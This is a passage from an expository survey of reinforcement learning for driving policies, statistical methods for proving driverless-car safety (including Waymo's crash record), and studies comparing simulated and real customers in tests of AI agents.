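Speed accounts for much of the difference in behaviour. Discounting makes early arrival worth more, so the unanchored policy reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and waited at junctions.

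The overall score hardly changed, however, because the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often. Copying people may account for part of this increase without making the driving worse. When the researchers replayed the expert's own movements in the simulator, 0.8% of those trips counted as leaving the road, and 1.2% did once they rounded the movements to the steps the policy can take.

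The phrase "30 minutes of human data" also omits the maps, starting positions and destinations that self-play took from 50,000 recorded scenes. Each destination was where a real road user was at the end of the recording. With only ten such scenes and the same anchor, the at-fault rate was 14%. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this information is much cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but it still comes from real traffic.

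*SPACeR* (2025) had used a similar method with a much larger anchor, a model trained on all 500,000 scenes. Running this model takes a lot of computing, so training stopped at a billion steps. The later results suggest that computing is better spent on more self-play with a small anchor, although the two studies differ in other ways, including how they handle pedestrians.

*TerraZero* (2026) argues that an earlier version of the method ties the policy to recorded behaviour, which keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. However, the anchored policy scored well above its anchor, which reached only 37% on the same kind of test. The objection still applies to driving habits. If Waymo's expert drivers are unusually careful, or drive in a way that is common only in the cities where they were recorded, the penalty favours that style everywhere.

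Even the best of these policies is far from ready for the road. An at-fault collision rate of 0.7% per nine-second scene equals one collision every 21 minutes, or every 14 kilometres at 40 km/h. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that human drivers have between one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres nationally. Errors in the simulation inflate the policy's collision rate but are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

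### Traffic that cannot react

Log replay can make the policy look more dangerous than it is, because recorded road users never respond to it. Suppose the policy stops for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver passed. The car behind, following 15 metres back at 10 metres per second, keeps coming and hits the stopped car a second and a half later. A real driver would usually brake. In nuPlan, another of Gigaflow's benchmarks, recorded pedestrians caused four of the policy's 15 collisions by walking into its car while it was standing still or trying to avoid them.

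Log replay can also hide danger, because recorded drivers don't react to the policy. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let Waymo's car merge, the policy gets the same gap however abruptly it merges. No recorded driver swerves when the policy does something odd, or gets impatient and overtakes it. Counting only at-fault collisions removes many of the unfair crashes, but it can also miss real mistakes. A policy that cuts in and brakes may be hit from behind, and the collision would then count as the other car's fault.

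This rule strongly affects the results in the main table. Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% without an anchor to 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor, so the total fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%. Perhaps the anchored car waits more often, and recorded cars run into it where real drivers would avoid it. But hesitant driving also causes real crashes. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious driver who breaks no law but gets rear-ended for doing something unexpected.

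The anchor may also help in this test in a way it would not on the road. The recorded traffic left room for Waymo's car at particular places and times. A policy that drives like the person in that car stays close to those places and times, while a faster policy arrives where the recorded drivers were not expecting a car.

Rule-based drivers provide a partial check because they can brake. Cornelisse and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. The rule-based cars used the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the Interstate 24 simulations.

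| 200 difficult scenes | Recorded traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| At-fault collisions, 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Score, no anchor | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Score, 30-minute anchor | 93.1% | 89.0% |

The anchor's benefit is smaller when the other cars can react. The remaining difference in at-fault collisions is too small to be sure of, and the difference in scores disappears. The advantage over imitation also shrinks in these scenes. The researchers write that it stays the same, but they give an at-fault rate of 2.7% for SMART with recorded traffic, almost the same as the 30-minute policy's.

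The anchor may still be useful with people, despite these results. The rule-based cars don't negotiate at junctions or misread another driver's intentions, so human-like driving gains little among them. Many of Gigaflow's collisions in Waymax also came from rule-based cars doing things few people would do.

A policy can also fit the test too closely. In another experiment, the team trained some policies against recorded traffic instead of copies of themselves. These policies had an at-fault rate of only 0.2–0.3% when tested with recordings, lower than any policy in the main table, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues' test with a cloned cook had the same problem.

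Learned driver models such as SMART react in more varied ways than a formula does, and their movements resemble recorded traffic more closely than those of any self-play policy in the study. But when SMART controlled every vehicle, 6.1% of its cars collided, so the simulated traffic would cause many of the crashes in such a test. SMART also learned how people respond to other people, and no recording yet shows how drivers in Tartu would treat a car they know gives way on the main road.

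### Cameras, new cities and real roads

All these policies receive exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. Yin et al. (2026) write in *Pictura* that fast simulators don't produce images and that the ones that do are slow. They propose drawing only boxes, lanes and lines from the driver's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces or lighting.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, which adds simple images to PufferDrive and runs 50,000 steps per second on one processor. Without images, PufferDrive reached 390,000 on the card that Cornelisse and colleagues used for timing. At Gigapixel's speed, their 20 billion steps would take more than four and a half days instead of about 14 hours, not counting the extra time a larger network would need. The Gigapixel team reports that the learned behaviour carries over to real-world observations after the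 part that interprets images is lightly adapted. This result concerns what the car sees and doesn't establish how other drivers would respond to it.

A policy moved to a new city may face different driving conventions. *Learning to drive in new cities without human demonstrations*, a 2026 study cited by Cornelisse and colleagues, used anchored self-play to adapt policies to a new city from its road maps and the starting positions of its traffic. Such data can teach a policy the shape of the junctions and which side of the road to use. Gigaflow, trained without any recorded driving, handled both left-hand and right-hand traffic in nuPlan. The Tartu policies also had a detailed map of their city, but they had not learned who gives way there. An anchor from elsewhere could teach a policy to yield in general, but perhaps not in the way the new city's drivers do.

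None of the three main projects has reported a test in real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to real roads an open question, and Sisask and colleagues still consider their collision rates too high for Tartu's streets.

PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, is closer to commercial use. It fills a simulator with self-play drivers and gives many of them conflicting aims, for example by ordering 60% to change lanes at once. It trains its SuperDrive system on the results and on more than 7 million miles of human driving. The company claims the system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but it gives no road results for a policy trained this way. A separate safety layer checks every path the learned policy proposes, so a road test of the truck would measure both together.

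## Proving a driverless car safe on public roads

A test on public roads includes the real drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that a simulator can only imitate. Its weakness is that serious crashes are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a car several times more dangerous than a human driver could cover millions of miles without killing anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a convincing test would need.

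### From clean miles to a safety claim

Let $p$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}.$$

A clean record supports the claim that the true rate is below $p$ only if a car with rate $p$ would probably have failed the test. For 95% confidence, such a car must have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

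With $p=1.09\times10^{-8}$, the required distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries and crashes are more common, so testing their rates takes much less driving, 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. These distances assume that the event being measured never occurs during the test. If one death occurs, the same claim about deaths requires about 435 million miles.

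All this shows only that the car is no worse than people. If its death rate is lower by a fraction $A$, the distance needed to demonstrate the improvement is roughly

$$n=\frac{6.2\,(1-A)}{A^2\,p},$$

where 6.2 is the constant for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock get more than 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99, while chance alone typically moves such a count by ten. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also moves during the test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles became safer.

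Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles to prove their cars safe before the public used them, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step. Driverless taxis have since accumulated miles while carrying passengers.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

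The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Both the Waymo and human rates are based on the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate.

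The table gives the main types of crash in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
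| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58. Because that count is so small, the interval is wider, roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

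The method has passed peer review. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison that covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in crashes in that comparison was also at intersections.

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Careful driving does less to prevent a car from being hit from behind. But the published table does not separate crashes in which Waymo's car was hit from those in which it hit the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't show whether unexpected braking contributes. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other. This exclusion matches the way police records count vehicles.

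### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had to send to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that a typical person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles.

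Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the 68% reduction has a range of about 60% to 76%. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement is good evidence because the institute used its own rules to choose the crashes.

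The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than human drivers had, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period, which may explain much of the difference. Waymo's result also depends on its human benchmark, which for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. Busy streets are more dangerous, so adjusting the benchmark for them is reasonable, but the result then depends on how well the adjustment works. The benchmark also changes between updates, and was 7.25 three months earlier.

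The correction for unreported crashes has a similar effect. In a September 2026 blog post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the 32% correction, the number of avoided crashes would be about 510 and the reduction would be 74%. Some correction is clearly necessary, but the exact number of people spared injury is much less certain than the finding that some were spared.

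Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo with an average driver. They argue that this benchmark includes old cars and distracted people, so Waymo's advantage might come mainly from modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The reductions relative to all drivers were only two percentage points larger, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

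A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to meet. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its internal tests, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate to compare with.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), considers the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

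### How much of this is reinforcement learning

The crash record measures the whole system of sensors, maps, software and remote staff, so it is not a test of reinforcement learning alone. The published figures don't separate the effects of software that engineers wrote, software that learned from human driving and software that learned by trial and error.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In the most difficult simulated situations, the combination failed over 38% less often than imitation alone. This makes it plausible that Waymo's fleet benefits from reinforcement learning, but a research result in simulation does not establish whether Waymo's taxis use it or how much it contributes to their safety.

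### What a software update does to the evidence

The formulas above assume that $p$ stays the same for the whole test, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its headline figures combine every version that has driven without a human driver. The company combines them because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for statistical analysis of each.

Between April and June 2026, the fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week. If a new version came out every six weeks, a hypothetical interval, each would drive about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes over that distance. If a version had none, its rate would be below 0.13 per million miles by the $3/p$ rule, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That would be useful evidence, but well short of demonstrating a 95% reduction, and six weeks of driving would provide almost no evidence about the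 rate of deaths.

Pooling the versions can also hide a bad one. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 31 of them over six weeks instead of 16, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Engineers who looked at the new version separately would probably notice. If the update doubled only the serious crashes, nobody could detect the change, because the expected number over six weeks would rise only from about 0.25 to 0.5.

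When a driverless car's system changes, the change determines how much of the safety evidence from earlier miles still applies. Correcting the speed limit stored for one street leaves most of that evidence valid, but a retrained network might behave differently on any street.

Waymo says it tests every candidate version against set criteria before release and uses the road record afterwards to check that this process works. Much of the evidence that a new version is safe therefore has to come from tests that can be run without waiting for crashes.

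### Making rare dangers common

One way to speed up a test is to make the surrounding traffic more dangerous and then correct for having done so. Let $x$ be everything that other road users do in one encounter, $p(x)$ its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $C(x)$ is 1 when the car crashes and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\sum_x p(x)\,C(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x).$$

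The tester draws encounters from $q$ and multiplies each crash by the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

In an invented example, another driver cuts in sharply once in 100,000 encounters, and the car under test then crashes one time in ten, so the true crash rate is one in a million encounters. If the tester makes the other driver cut in during half of the encounters, 1,000 encounters produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the normal cut-in rate divided by the test rate, or $0.00001/0.5=0.00002$. The estimated crash rate is $50\times0.00002/1{,}000$, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. Counting 50 crashes in ordinary traffic would take about 50 million encounters.

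The method gets harder when an encounter has many steps, because the steps' weights multiply. For example, a driver might brake at each step with probability 0.1 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 in the test. Each step then has a weight of 0.2 if the driver brakes and 1.8 otherwise. Changing the braking probability at one step makes the test about 1.6 times less efficient. Changing it at ten steps makes the test 140 times less efficient, because a few encounters with huge weights dominate the result, and changing it at a hundred makes the test useless.

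In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic, not the car under test. The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and learn when a dangerous move will reveal the most about the car. Nearly all moments of driving are harmless and teach these drivers nothing, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones that remained. They report that their tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. In some of the tests, a real automated car on a physical track reacted to simulated vehicles around it.

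The estimate is only as accurate as $p(x)$, the model of how people behave. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is three in a million, but the estimate will be one in a million however long the test runs. The statistical margin of error doesn't reflect this mistake, since it covers only random sampling error. If the model gives some dangerous move a probability of zero, a crash caused by that move gets a weight of zero and is left out of the estimate.

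Recordings of ordinary traffic can give good estimates of $p(x)$ among human drivers. They are less reliable around a robotaxi, because people may cut in front of it more often once they know that it always brakes, as the staff did with the lobby robot. Even a faster test of a new policy therefore needs some data from real traffic around a car running that policy.

Replaying past crashes in simulation avoids the need for a full traffic model, but it tests the software only against dangers that human drivers have already produced. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reconstructions could not include dangers that arise only when a city has hundreds of driverless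 cars.

### The power cut and the school buses

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that day that the replies came late.

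The mileage formulas treat each mile as an independent trial. Here the cars' failures were correlated, because many cars ran the same software, met the same problem within hours and relied on the same remote staff. Fleet size also mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and each car sends one every five minutes. A hundred cars send 20 requests a minute and get quick answers, but five hundred send 100, and the queue grows by 50 every minute. A trial of the smaller fleet would not have revealed this problem, even in a real power cut.

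More miles of ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem either. The evidence has to come from large power cuts, and running more cars in the same city does not produce more of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten large power cuts leads to blocked streets, a company would need to observe 29 without such a failure. Simulating the whole fleet with the traffic lights off and a realistic number of remote workers would be much quicker, but somebody has to think of including the remote workers. A test like Feng and colleagues', which varies only the behaviour of nearby drivers, would not find a queue of requests in the control room.

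In autumn 2025, Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted at least 19 violations, including several after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December Waymo issued a recall, which for a driverless car can mean a software update rather than a trip to a workshop.

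Ordinary driving could have revealed this problem, and eventually did. If a car wrongly passes 2% of the stopped school buses it meets, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation in 150 encounters. A large fleet would meet that many buses quickly during term time, but might meet hardly any if it were tested mostly at night or in the summer holidays.

Crash statistics leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone or blocking a junction during a power cut. The evidence of violations in Austin came from cameras instead.

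The same cameras could test the repair. Under the $3/p$ rule, supporting a claim that the updated cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all with the same software version.

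## Simulated customers compared with real ones

A customer service agent for a shop or an airline reads messages, looks things up in a database and writes replies. Engineers can copy the database exactly but not the customers, so they usually test the agent with a user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the human user of another AI system.

Researchers use simulated customers mainly because they are cheaper than real ones. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5 to $7 on each of the 909 conversations between people and AI assistants in *SimulatorArena*, while a simulated conversation cost 2 to 17 cents. Reinforcement learning can take many thousands of conversations, and early in training the agent performs too badly for anyone to want to talk to it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one set of training environments for persuasion, travel planning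 and tool use, all of which use a language model to simulate the user.

### A shop with one right answer

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra. Its retail version has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read or change the database with 15 tools, and it must follow a rulebook. (Yao and colleagues call the rulebook a policy, but it is a written text, unlike the policy that an agent learns.) A second version simulates an airline. The two versions have 165 tasks in total.

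The customer is a language model with secret instructions. In one task, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose between the return and the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short.

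Code then checks the result. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome, in which the bottle is returned and nothing else has changed. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. An agent can still earn the reward while breaking a rule, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

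A shop also needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, $\text{pass}^2$ is 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its $\text{pass}^8$ was only about 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have been 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

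Those scores are long out of date, but the design is still in use. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which both the agent and the customer have tools, as when a technician helps someone fix a phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) also uses a simulated customer and needs no people during the test.

### Putting 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people. They recruited 451 American adults online and gave them τ-bench's instructions. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The same agent then did the same tasks with 31 simulators. The tools and the database stayed the same, so any change in the agent's success rate came from the change in customers, which is the human part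 of the sim-to-real gap.

The team compared four kinds of behaviour:

- Communication style, such as the length of messages and how many contain polite words.
- Information pattern, such as how much the customer writes in the first two messages and how many order numbers or email addresses each message contains.
- Clarification, such as questions, expressions of doubt and objections.
- Reaction to errors, measured by emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.

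Each kind combines several measures. For a measure with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is the Dice overlap,

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1%, so the overlap is $100\times2/30$, or 6.7. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, for an overlap of 66.7. Half the human rate would give the same score. Because the overlap depends on ratios, it can exaggerate differences in rare behaviour. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of messages and a simulator never does, the overlap is 0, even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point.

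The fifth measure is whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b/N$ is the share of tasks at level $b$ and each $\hat p$ is a success rate. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With people, the agent solves 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and with a simulator 90% and 30%. The overall rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10.

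After each conversation, the customer rated the agent. The sixth measure, $V$, is 100 minus the average difference between simulated and human ratings, as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+V\big).$$

Comparing the three groups of people with one another gives 92.7, a realistic ceiling for a simulator. The best simulator reached 76.0.

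| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
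| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Newer models are not reliably better at simulating customers, as the two Gemini models show. The index can also mislead someone who cares about only one component. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing was very unlike a person's, and its score is one of the lowest, but its calibration error was as small as the error between groups of people. It would be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating success rates alone.

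### Polite, complete and hard to annoy

In one task, the customer has to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, a human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

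In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person answered curtly and repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and agreed to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Overall, GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and changed its plan in 19%, compared with 8% for people. These counts come from matching words across whole conversations, so they do not measure what customers do immediately after an error.

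Asking a simulator to behave more like a person can make some of its behavior more realistic and some less. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

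### An easier customer, or a more obedient one

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The highest of 31 results is probably due partly to luck, but a 14-point difference is too large to be chance alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode" by removing ambiguity and impatience.

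Another explanation is that people are worse than simulated customers at following a script. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success only if the database ends up exactly as the instructions require. If a participant forgets to mention the pet bed, the agent fails even if it does everything the participant asked. Real customers cannot cause this kind of failure because they have no script to follow.

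Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Lost in Simulation*. They ran their own human study on τ-bench's retail tasks and looked for the cause of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers, and the agent for 24% and 49% respectively. Some of the customers' errors were misunderstandings that would also occur in a real shop, while others were departures from the script. The success rate with paid players may therefore underestimate how well an agent would serve real customers.

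Other features of the study could push the result the other way. The participants had no money at stake, so they had little reason to get angry. The researchers also kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role well. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If the most unruly customers were among those removed, the remaining ones resemble simulators more than the full group did. The discarded games in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study raised the same problem.

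Nobody has measured the size of these effects. A shop could do so by having both participants and simulators replay a sample of real customers' requests, then comparing all three groups.

### Ratings and rewards

Simulated customers also rate agents more generously than real customers do. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1. On a three-point scale for how human-like the agent seemed, its ratings averaged 1.11 points above people's, or 55% of the range. Its overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the range, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

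The benchmark's own reward did not match people's opinions either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received one. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were almost the same in both groups.

Some of this disagreement is expected. In certain tasks, the rules forbid what the customer wants, and a good agent refuses. Of the conversations that people marked as correctly refused, 81% earned the reward. People can also be wrong. An agent may send a refund to the wrong card and tell the customer it is on its way, and few customers would check the tool calls. The reward is zero in that case, but it is also zero when an agent finds another acceptable solution. Later audits also found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards. An agent trained to maximise this reward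 would get better at reaching the listed outcome, which seems to have little to do with what customers notice.

### Whose customers?

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

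| American participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 0.117 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 0.203 |

The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. Among people aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries, success rates were between 43% and 46%, with no statistically significant differences between countries. A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone, so it would have hidden the gap between the two American groups.

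Measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks. Agents never solved these with simulated customers but solved 30.8% of them with American participants. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They labelled a task hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, but an agent that solves a task 20% of the time still has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Further simulated attempts would probably have produced some successes. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

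### A more favourable result

Simulated users did better in *SimulatorArena*. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work with nine assistants on maths problems or documents such as emails and blog posts, then rate the assistants. The researchers repeated the tasks with simulated users and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

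With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o playing a maths student wrote 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. The team then gave it a profile of the person it was replacing, including message length and how often that person asked for explanations. Its messages shrank to 24 words, and the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For documents, a profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70.

These results are compatible with the less favourable ones because a simulator can rank agents correctly even when its success rates are wrong, as it would if it added 14 points to every agent's score. The profiles also gave the simulator an advantage, since GPT-4o extracted them from the same conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce. A company testing a new assistant would have to use profiles from earlier users.

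A correlation of 0.77 is enough to separate strong assistants from weak ones, but not to separate assistants of nearly equal quality. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, GPT-5 scored 8.89 as a maths tutor and GPT-4.1 scored 8.87, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other.

### Why a good assistant makes a poor customer

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with what the other party wants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes assistants worse at playing users, who type as little as possible, reveal their requests bit by bit and stick to them.

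In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed help wouldn't know it either. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80% of the time. Assistant models prompted to play users also rarely ended a conversation when a real user would have.

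An alternative simulator, UserLM-8b, learned from about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It was trained to predict the user's messages, given a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, whereas models are ordinarily trained to predict the assistant's replies. It stayed in role 94% of the time. It worked better when training started from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant.

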